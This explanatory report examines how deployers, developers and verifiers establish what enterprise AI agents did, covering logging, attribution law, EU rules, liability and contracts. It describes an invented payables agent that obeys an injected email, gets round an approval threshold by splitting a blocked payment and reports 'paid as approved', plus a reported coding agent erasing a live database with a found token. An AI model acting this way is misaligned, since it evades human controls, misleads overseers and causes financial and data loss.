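# Who must verify what an enterprise AI agent did: the responsibilities of deployers, developers and independent verifiers

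## The parties around an enterprise agent and what verification means

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal and software tools to carry them out. Companies use such agents to pay invoices, change records and write to customers, often with little supervision of the individual steps. When an action goes wrong, or someone outside the company disputes it, the company has to establish what the agent did and on whose authority. Verification means checking a claim about the agent's actions against evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account. This is difficult because several firms build and run the parts of one agent, and the company that must explain an action may hold only some of the evidence.

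### How an agent works

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides an agent into parts. A language model plans and chooses actions. Written instructions set the agent's role and limits, and a memory may hold information from earlier work. Tools connect the agent to other software, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. A tool call is a single request from the agent to that software, such as a database query or a payment order.

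These parts run in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's programming agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software around the model sends it the user's request, the instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a request for a tool call or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

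That closing message may be inaccurate. The model writes it, it marks the end of the loop, and nothing in the loop as Bolin describes it checks the message against what the tools did. The agent's working history is no substitute for a log either, because Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model to take in. An investigator also can't establish what the agent did by running the task again. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical.

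Companies give agents different amounts of freedom. At one end of IMDA's scale, a person approves every step, and at the other a person only observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards. An arrangement between the two suits finance departments. The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount.

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts the details, looks up the vendor in the company's accounting software and drafts a purchase invoice, which a human supervisor can review. The agent can create new vendors but not approve them. Each new vendor stays blocked until a person clears it, usually after someone has phoned the vendor's finance department. The agent works through the software's screens much as an employee would, and when the software rejects an entry, it can process the error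 message and try again with different input. This is useful for correcting a wrongly formatted date, but it could also lead the agent to work around a spending limit.

### Who stands around the agent

The model developer trains the underlying model. The agent vendor builds the product around it, including the instructions and the connections to tools. "Developer" here covers both, and the equivalent term in EU law is "provider". The platform is the cloud or software service on which the agent runs, and it may keep the agent's logs. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority.

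One firm can have several of these roles. According to IMDA's updated version of the framework, a company that develops and uses its own agent is both system provider and deployer. Microsoft supplies both the Payables Agent and the accounting software in which the agent works.

Within the deployer, the employee who gives the agent a task often did not choose the product or set its limits. In an IMDA case study, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting agent among the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, the team that builds and monitors the agent, and the staff who review its drafts. Resolving a dispute may therefore require tracing the delegation chain, which runs from the person who gave authority, through any intermediate agents, to the software that acted.

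An agent's actions can affect firms or people outside the deployer, such as suppliers or customers. An auditor examines the deployer's accounts and controls, and a regulator enforces the law. An independent verifier checks the deployer's or developer's claims and has no stake in the result. An auditor may fill that role, but a consultant whom the agent vendor pays to defend its product does not.

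The affected outsider usually starts with the least information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which harmful behaviour is visible but nobody can link it to the operator who controls the agent. It proposes planting content, called "canaries", that allows authorised parties and the vendor to recover the session and account behind the agent, though the outsider still depends on the vendor's cooperation.

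### The morning after an invented payment

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A supplier calls to say that €48,000 due the day before has not arrived. The employee who gave the agent the task opens its report, which reads "paid as approved". Both statements could be true, since the money may have left the manufacturer without reaching the supplier. "Approved" is also ambiguous, because someone might have approved the invoice, the payment or neither.

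In the invented case, the agent read an email that changed the supplier's bank details and tried to send €48,000 to the new account. A rule requiring human approval above €25,000 blocked the payment. The agent then paid €24,000 twice and wrote its report. That morning, nobody at the manufacturer knew about the blocked attempt or had a particular reason to look for one.

Each party would come to the case with its own questions.

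| Party | What it would want to know |
|---|---|
| Employee who gave the task | Whether the task covered a change of bank details, and whose approval the report refers to |
| Deployer | Where the money went, whether the bank can recover it, and whether the agent has paid other invoices in the same way |
| Supplier | When it will get its money, and whether an intruder sent the email from its own mailbox |
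| Agent vendor | Whether the product failed or worked as the customer had configured it |
| Model developer | Whether the model treated the email as an instruction, and why its report left out the refusal |
| Platform | Whether anyone misused an account, and whether its logs for that night are complete |
| Auditor | Whether the approval rule worked, for this payment and for the rest of the year |
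| Regulator | Whether the company exercised the oversight that the law demands |

Much of verification consists of answering three questions, which Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Auditable Agents* about an agent whose email disclosed information it should have withheld: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, a marketing page for identity software, adds a fourth question that matters while the agent is still running: whether the company can revoke the agent's authority immediately and everywhere.

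### Five activities that people run together

People discussing "accountable" agents tend to merge five activities, although a company can succeed at one and fail at the next. Authorising an action means permitting it, either beforehand or when it arises. Recording means storing evidence of the action, its context and its authorisation; this evidence is the audit record. Reconstruction means working out from evidence what the agent did, in what order and on whose authority. Verification means checking a particular claim, such as "paid as approved", against evidence independent of the agent. Accountability means having to answer for the action, which includes explaining it and bearing the consequences if it was wrong.

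A person can approve an agent's action without leaving a record that proves it. *Right to History* (2026) gives the example of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, which can pause an agent but leaves no verifiable history of the pause. A manager might properly approve a payment during such a pause and be unable to prove it a month later. Logs can also be incomplete without the deployer's knowledge. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant let users access sensitive files without leaving audit log entries. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not notify customers, who had no way of knowing that their logs were incomplete.

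A record may lack the detail needed to reconstruct what an agent did. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent's call to a database but omits both the query and the data that came back. They also describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, changes the content and sends the second version with human approval. If the log leaves out the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the policy. Similarly, in the invented payment example, the two entries of €24,000 look routine unless the record also shows the refused payment of €48,000.

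Reconstructing what an agent did can produce a coherent story that nobody has verified. In one hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because everything happens under the agent's trusted identity, so an investigator could put every entry in order and still reach the wrong conclusion. The underlying weakness is that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting systems and payments can collapse a company's separate financial controls into one identity, as PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) notes. One account then does the jobs of two employees who might once have checked each other.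 Verification needs evidence from outside that account, such as the bank's statement, the approval system's own entry or a call to the supplier on a number already on file.

Nian and colleagues distinguish three possible results of checking a record against a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the matter is undecidable because the record lacks a field that the check requires. "We found no evidence of a violation" can describe the first result or the third, so a deployer reporting to a supplier or a regulator should say which it means.

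Finally, even when the facts are undisputed, nobody may be accountable for them. The governance practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worry about agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. In the invented case, the vendor and the manufacturer might agree on the sequence of events, but the vendor might blame the manufacturer's payment limit while the manufacturer blames the vendor's agent.

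A company can be accountable in the everyday sense, meaning answerable for what its agent did, without any evidence of what happened. The manufacturer, for example, could pay the supplier again, bear the whole loss and still be unable to explain it. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which means leaving enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct and verify what the system did. Their claim holds for accountability in the narrow sense they use, an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility.

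### Where the duty and the evidence part

Jankov and Piernot (2026) analyse this mismatch in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. For a challenged decision, such as a rejected job application or a declined loan, they ask which organisation bore the legal duty and whether anyone can reconstruct how the decision came about. They find that EU law is making the first question easier to answer. The second is harder, because the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs.

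A single decision by an enterprise agent can depend on models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions. The company using the agent, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the model's developer may each control some of these. Responsibility for configuration and updates may be divided or shared among them.

According to Jankov and Piernot, the connections that companies build to AI services often log inputs and outputs but omit the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds and any later processing of the result. For the invented payment, such a log might contain the email as input and "paid as approved" as output. It would not show which supplier record the agent had consulted, or that two payments of €24,000 went through because the €25,000 threshold applied to each payment separately.

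Delay makes this worse because developers update or replace hosted models, and even an unchanged model can behave differently as its inputs and the logic around it change. Tests that a company ran in spring may not reflect how the system behaves in autumn, and without version records it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced the disputed result.

The duty to explain what an agent did tends to fall on the deployer, although liability rules are more varied. IMDA holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, practitioners report that deployers struggle to keep human oversight of every agent and its decisions. Vendors' instructions can also put responsibility on the deployer. Microsoft, for example, tells users of the Payables Agent to always review drafts before approval. IMDA advises deployers to ask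 outside suppliers for disclosures and for features such as logs of tool calls, and to narrow the agent's task or look elsewhere if these are lacking. Deployers have to do this before signing the contract, because they cannot later obtain logs that were never kept.

It is uncertain how common the gap is. Jankov and Piernot's "often" is their judgement as practitioners. Nian and colleagues make the stronger claim that their three questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems, but one of their main measurements, 617 security findings across six open-source projects, is a count of security weaknesses, not failed investigations. The gap is also rarely total. The invented manufacturer can learn from its bank that morning that two payments of €24,000 went to an unfamiliar account. But it may need a log kept by the agent vendor or the platform to find out that the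 agent had first tried to send €48,000 and been refused.

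## Establishing who is legally responsible for what the agent does

The hypothetical manufacturer needs the vendor's log to learn how its payment went wrong. The supplier will demand its money with or without the log, and the manufacturer's lawyers will have to respond under several bodies of law. Contract law and agency law determine whose act the payment was. Liability law determines who must compensate whoever suffered the loss. AI statutes add duties that a company can breach even when nobody suffers a loss. Different companies can be responsible under each body of law. For example, a deployer may have to treat a payment as its own, but may have broken no AI statute and may still have a claim against the vendor.

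### Whose act it was

In law, attribution means treating an act as the act of a particular person or company. The oldest model for it is agency law, which governs people who act for others. When a purchasing manager signs a contract within the authority given by the employer, the contract binds the employer. It may also bind the employer when the manager exceeds a private limit, such as a €10,000 cap on purchases, if the employer led the seller to believe that the manager had the authority. The seller usually has no way of knowing about such a limit.

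An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot hold authority, own money or pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US law that courts often follow, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The comparison with a purchasing manager still helps explain limits, because the manufacturer's €25,000 threshold is also a private rule that honest outsiders cannot see. It no longer holds when the agent exceeds those limits. An outsider can sometimes sue a human agent who claimed authority he lacked, but cannot sue software, so the whole loss falls on the companies and people involved.

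US states wrote the instrument view into statute long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was the act of that person or of a program the person uses. If a company's stock-control program orders goods when supplies run low, the order is the company's, just as it would be if a clerk had typed it. Section 14 deals with the objection that nobody meant to make the contract. In Maine's version, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

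Section 9 also allows a party to prove attribution in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked, and the effect of the record depends on the surrounding circumstances. A company that wants to disown an order therefore has to produce evidence, for example that an intruder rather than its own agent used the credentials.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025), addresses who is responsible when an automated system does something its user did not expect. It binds nobody until a state enacts it. It covers computer systems that can act without a person reviewing each step, including systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they have not, the action is attributed to the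 person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to deny attribution. Under Article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system.

Article 8 gives some protection to a user whose agent does something unexpected. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 50,000 valves from a seller that has shipped the buyer 500 a month for years. The order is still attributed to the buyer, but the seller may be unable to enforce it, and the dispute will depend largely on what the seller knew or should have known.

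Under either text, the two invented payments of €24,000 are the manufacturer's acts, but the supplier's invoice is ordinarily still unpaid because the money went to a stranger. The manufacturer may have to pay again. It could argue that the supplier let an intruder into its mailbox, but whether that reduces the debt depends on national law and on evidence of where the email came from.

Courts reached similar results for much simpler machines. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, describes a 1972 US ruling that held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. The Moffatt case came before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt bought a full-fare ticket after Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this.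 The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*.

The decision is weaker authority on AI than its fame suggests. Barry Sookman notes a report that the airline had not built the chatbot with AI. If so, the tribunal only confirmed the older law on programmed tools. The case is more useful as an example of why evidence matters. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. But the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care.

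### How far responsibility reaches the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

Even when an agent's actions are attributed to the deployer, the vendor may also be responsible. The leading US case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let others proceed. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court held that a vendor may be liable as an employer if employers have delegated their traditional functions to it. In this ruling, "agent" has its legal meaning and refers to Workday the company.

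According to the law firm Seyfarth, the court accepted that spreadsheets and email programs carry no delegated responsibility, but distinguished Workday's tools because they allegedly rejected candidates and recommended whom to advance. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) traces this distinction through the later rulings. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together, but only if their applications had gone through Workday's AI features. It excluded applicants whom an employer had screened solely on criteria the employer chose.

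A similar distinction would apply to the invented payment. The manufacturer set the €25,000 threshold and applied it to single payments, so the threshold looks like the employer's own filter. Splitting a refused payment into two smaller ones looks more like something the vendor's product did. But Workday's potential liability rests on anti-discrimination statutes, and a court hearing a payment dispute would need another legal basis for holding the vendor liable.

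No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants can bring "disparate impact" claims under the federal age discrimination law, meaning claims that a seemingly neutral practice falls harder on older people (HR Dive, 2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court again refused to dismiss claims in June. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to reject a wider class action and to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that, for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

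Workday's argument about missing evidence follows partly from the fact that its customers hold the evidence. The applicants asked for the customers' applicant data, and the court refused. Strydom reports that the court did so because the customers own the data under Workday's standard contract, and because the data is stored in separate, password-protected accounts that the contract bars Workday from freely accessing. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of one feature were legally privileged, since its lawyers had used them to give advice. Applicants must therefore show what the software did to them while many different employers hold the records. Those employers cannot count on Workday's tests to defend their own decisions.

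### Whether anyone can plead that the AI acted alone

In California, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from AB 316, a state law in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the system, which includes model developers, agent vendors and deployers.

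AB 316 creates no liability of its own. The plaintiff must still prove whatever the claim requires, such as negligence and a causal link to the harm. Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. If the invented manufacturer sued its vendor in California, the vendor could not argue in its defence that the agent had split the payment by itself. It could argue that the manufacturer had chosen a threshold that anyone could avoid by splitting a payment in two. The manufacturer could answer that the vendor knew its agent retried blocked actions in a different form. The dispute would then be about what each company did and knew, which evidence can settle.

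Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 the state's SB 5 has barred them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

Autonomy can still matter where the law requires intent. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan recounts Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026. Ohm agrees that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but considers the hacking laws a poor fit for agents. A crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for instance, requires that a person intentionally access a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that its operator never meant it to touch, the operator may be liable for negligence but not guilty of a crime under that Act.

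### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act assigns duties and leaves compensation to other laws. It places most duties on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer has fewer duties. The duties concerning logs apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are mainly safety-related systems in regulated products such as machinery, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement.

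| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the design | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions for use, including, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the automatic logs that are under its control |

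Articles 19 and 26 both require a company to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Both articles cover only logs "under their control", so the duty falls on whichever company controls them. The vendor probably controls the logs if it hosts the agent and the deployer sees only a dashboard, while the deployer controls them if it runs the agent on its own servers. A cloud platform that is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system has no duty under either article, even if the only copy of the logs is on its machines.

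Six months is also a short time for a dispute, because an auditor who examines a January payment the following spring could find that the company had lawfully deleted the log. Article 12 requires the system to record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need for monitoring, but not a full transcript of the agent's work. A provider could dispute whether one refused payment is such an event.

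Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system and leaves it high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the manufacturer tells its payables agent to rate individual employees by their expense claims and report the worst to their managers. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so the manufacturer could take on the provider's duties, including the design of the logging, for a product it bought. The original provider then has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Hennis (2026) warns in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that a vendor's contract terms can also leave the customer with the provider's obligations.

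The Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that buys a recruitment agent in 2026 might therefore never have these duties for it, but agents change often, and a substantial modification would end the exemption.

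The invented payables agent falls outside the high-risk rules. The nearest entry in Annex III covers assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, which paying a company's invoice does not involve. The agent is also not a safety component of a machine. Many other enterprise agents, such as those that write code, reconcile accounts or answer questions about deliveries, fall outside the rules for the same reasons. A tool that ranks ten job applicants is high-risk, but an agent that moves €50 million between corporate accounts can fall outside the category, because classification does not depend on the amount of money at stake.

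Article 6 exempts agents that work in an Annex III field but pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. Article 50 separately requires the provider of an agent that writes to customers to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it does not require anyone to keep a log. The supplier could not invoke the AI Act's logging articles in the dispute over the €48,000, either in 2026 or after December 2027.

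### When the developer has to pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes developers liable for some harm without proof that they were negligent. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the older regime still covers earlier ones. The directive treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. The injured person has to prove only a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Hennis points out that deployers could also be liable, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

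Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date, and claimants sue under those national laws. Most of the rules must be the same in every state, but some can differ. For example, a state may, within limits, deny manufacturers the defence that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A vendor that sells an agent across Europe therefore has to check the law in each country where it might face a claim.

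The rules on proof help claimants because the developer holds most of the evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

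A further presumption, particularly suited to AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. If the claimant then shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, which gives a developer a good reason to keep records of versions, tests and known faults. This incentive is limited because a defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and a log kept for six months may be gone by then.

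However, the directive does not cover most enterprise disputes. Only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes or purely financial losses. The manufacturer's claim for €48,000 fails because the manufacturer is a company and its loss is purely financial. Hennis's example of a sales team's agent that wrongly merges two customer records and destroys one customer's history also falls outside the directive, because the data was used for work. A private customer would have a more promising claim if a defect caused an online storage company's agent to erase their family photographs.

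The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A business that wants its money back from a developer must therefore rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

The United States has no equivalent directive, and its regulators are using existing powers. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, spoke about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it complies, nobody would say, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" According to Hennis, Ferguson added that some companies had described systems acting beyond human control, but that later reviews of the audit trails had shown the systems carrying out instructions. Reuters interpreted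 the remarks as aimed at developers that instruct agents.

Ferguson made these comments at a conference, and they have no legal force. He also said it was too early for new laws. But Zweifel-Keegan expects the comments to work as an unofficial federal standard that will require companies to keep unalterable logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits applied. The FTC has issued no such requirement. It has become more active, though. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that it opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR over agent safety controls and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

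As a commissioner in 2024, however, Ferguson dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, a developer whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because customers might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers, and under his leadership the FTC later cancelled the order. The two positions are compatible if whoever gives the instructions is responsible for the result. A developer would then answer for what its own agent does at its direction, but might not answer for a customer's misuse of its tool. This rule would not resolve the invented case, because an employee gave the agent its task and the vendor wrote its standing instructions.

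### Who should bear the loss

One argument for making the deployer pay is that it controls the agent's permissions. The manufacturer that deployed the agent let it read the mailbox, edit bank details and order payments, and could have withheld any of these permissions. It also knows its business, so a clerk there might have found it odd that a supplier of ten years had suddenly changed banks, while the vendor knew nothing about that supplier. The manufacturer also keeps the savings from automation, so it seems fair that it should bear the costs. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) ties responsibility to the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

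The weakness of this argument is that a company can control an agent's permissions without controlling how it behaves. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 in which a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. After running into a credential problem, the agent found an access token for PocketOS's cloud hosting in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the volume storing the live database. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. But a company can't foresee every way an agent might misuse what it can read, and it can't retrain a model that treats a credential it happens to find as permission to use it.

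The main argument for making developers pay for such faults is that they can repair them. A fault in a widely used agent also recurs across customers. Workday, for example, says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If a payables agent split refused payments at a thousand companies, each company might see two unremarkable transfers and have no reason to investigate. The vendor could notice the pattern and correct it for every customer, and liability would give it a financial reason to look.

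Developers can reasonably object that they do not see each customer's approval rules, and that the same model may draft a newsletter in one company and move money in another. If they had to cover every loss, they would probably raise prices for careful customers to cover the losses of careless ones, or refuse to let agents handle payments. This objection is stronger for the model developer than for the agent vendor, because a vendor that sells a product specifically for paying invoices knows that approval thresholds exist and can test how its agent handles them.

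Dividing the loss by fault fits the invented payment better than either extreme, because the loss required two failures. The manufacturer applied its threshold to each payment separately, and the agent tried again with smaller amounts. If either had not happened, the money would not have left without human approval. The practical objection is that dividing fault is slow and expensive and requires evidence from both companies, and the supplier could wait years for its money while they blame each other.

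The best answer to that objection is to separate the supplier's claim from the dispute over fault. The deployer pays the supplier in full and then recovers a share from the developer. The supplier deals with one known company, and the developer still has a reason to fix its product. Attribution rules already make the deployer answerable to the supplier, since they treat the agent's acts as the deployer's. Recovery from the developer is much less certain, because the deployer can recover only what it can prove and what its contract allows.

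### How contracts move the loss

Software contracts shift losses mainly through caps and indemnities. A cap limits what one party can owe the other, however large the loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from a particular kind of claim, usually one brought by an outsider. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 show a common pattern. They capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the indemnities themselves. They also excluded most indirect losses, such as lost profits.

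Suppose the invented manufacturer pays its agent vendor €12,000 a year under similar terms. Even if a court found the vendor entirely at fault for the missing €48,000, the manufacturer would recover at most €12,000. It could recover nothing if the court classed the misdirected money as an indirect loss. A cap tied to fees does not reflect how much money an agent can move, so a cheap agent with access to a large bank account leaves the deployer with almost all of the risk.

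Indemnities often cover a different risk. In the same terms, OpenAI promised to protect customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, and customers promised to protect OpenAI against claims arising from their own applications, their inputs and use that broke the agreement. An intellectual property indemnity would not help the manufacturer when a supplier demands payment of an invoice. A deployer that wants cover for unauthorised transactions has to negotiate for it, with a cap based on the agent's payment limits instead of its subscription price.

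These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. The supplier never signed the vendor's contract, so the cap does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the supplier. A developer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive.

The manufacturer and the supplier can also agree on their own rules. Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to an attribution procedure the parties have chosen. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for automated dealings between companies, but the May 2026 text is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved. Even a simple clause could have helped in the invented case, such as one under which new bank details take effect only after a named person at the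 supplier confirms them by telephone. The email alone would then have changed nothing between the two companies, and paying the new account would clearly have been the manufacturer's mistake.

The manufacturer's best claim against the vendor relies on an exception to the cap. Under terms like OpenAI's, the manufacturer would have to prove gross negligence. It might do so by showing that other customers had reported split payments to the vendor and that the vendor had left the agent unchanged, but the vendor would hold those reports.

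## Deciding which party must be able to reconstruct the actions

The hypothetical manufacturer lacks several pieces of evidence it needs, including the vendor's file of complaints. None of the companies involved could reconstruct the payment from its own records alone. The table shows who usually holds each kind of evidence when an agent vendor hosts the agent and uses another company's model.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it could settle in the invented case |
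|---|---|---|
| Prompts and configuration | The agent vendor has the standing instructions; the deployer has the employee's request and its own settings | Whether anyone had told the agent what to do when a rule blocks a payment |
| Tool calls and results | Whoever runs the agent's loop, usually the agent vendor or the platform | That the agent tried to send €48,000, met a refusal and then sent €24,000 twice |
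| Model version | The model developer, and the agent vendor that chose the model | Whether the agent began splitting payments after an update |
| Raw reasoning | The model developer, if anyone | What the model wrote between the refusal and the first €24,000 |
| Approvals | The deployer | Whether a person approved anything |
| Platform logs | The platform | Whether someone else used the agent's credentials |
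| Receiving systems' records | The bank, and the deployer through its accounting software | Where the money went, and when the supplier's bank details changed |

The refused payment never reached the bank, so proof of the refusal has to come from the log of tool calls, or from the manufacturer's approval system if it logs the payments it blocks.

### What model developers keep and hand over

The records a deployer can get from a model developer depend on how the deployer bought the agent. A company whose staff use the developer's own application, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork or an agent inside OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, is the developer's customer and can export records under its own contract. The hypothetical manufacturer bought its agent from a vendor that uses the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The vendor is the developer's customer, so the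 manufacturer has no account with the developer and can't export records itself.

API customers should expect developers to keep their prompts and responses only briefly. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep them by default, except for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* instead gives deletion within 30 days as the general rule, so a vendor would be wise to confirm the period in its contract. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API also stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.

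Both companies also offer to store an agent's sessions for the customer, and those records last much longer. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI also stores the data behind its agents endpoint until it is deleted. In a dispute over a vendor's product, however, the vendor is the customer, so it can delete the records.

In the invented case, the supplier called the next morning, when all the copies kept for only 30 days still existed. If the supplier had noticed the missing money six weeks later, while reconciling its accounts, those copies would have been deleted before anyone knew there was a dispute.

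Some customers sign zero-retention contracts, which bar the model developer from keeping prompts or responses after it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible API customers, and Anthropic offers a similar arrangement. An agent vendor might sign such a contract to reassure its own customers about confidentiality, but the contract would also eliminate a copy of the prompts and responses that the vendor could not edit. If the vendor's own log were incomplete, there would be no developer copy to check it against.

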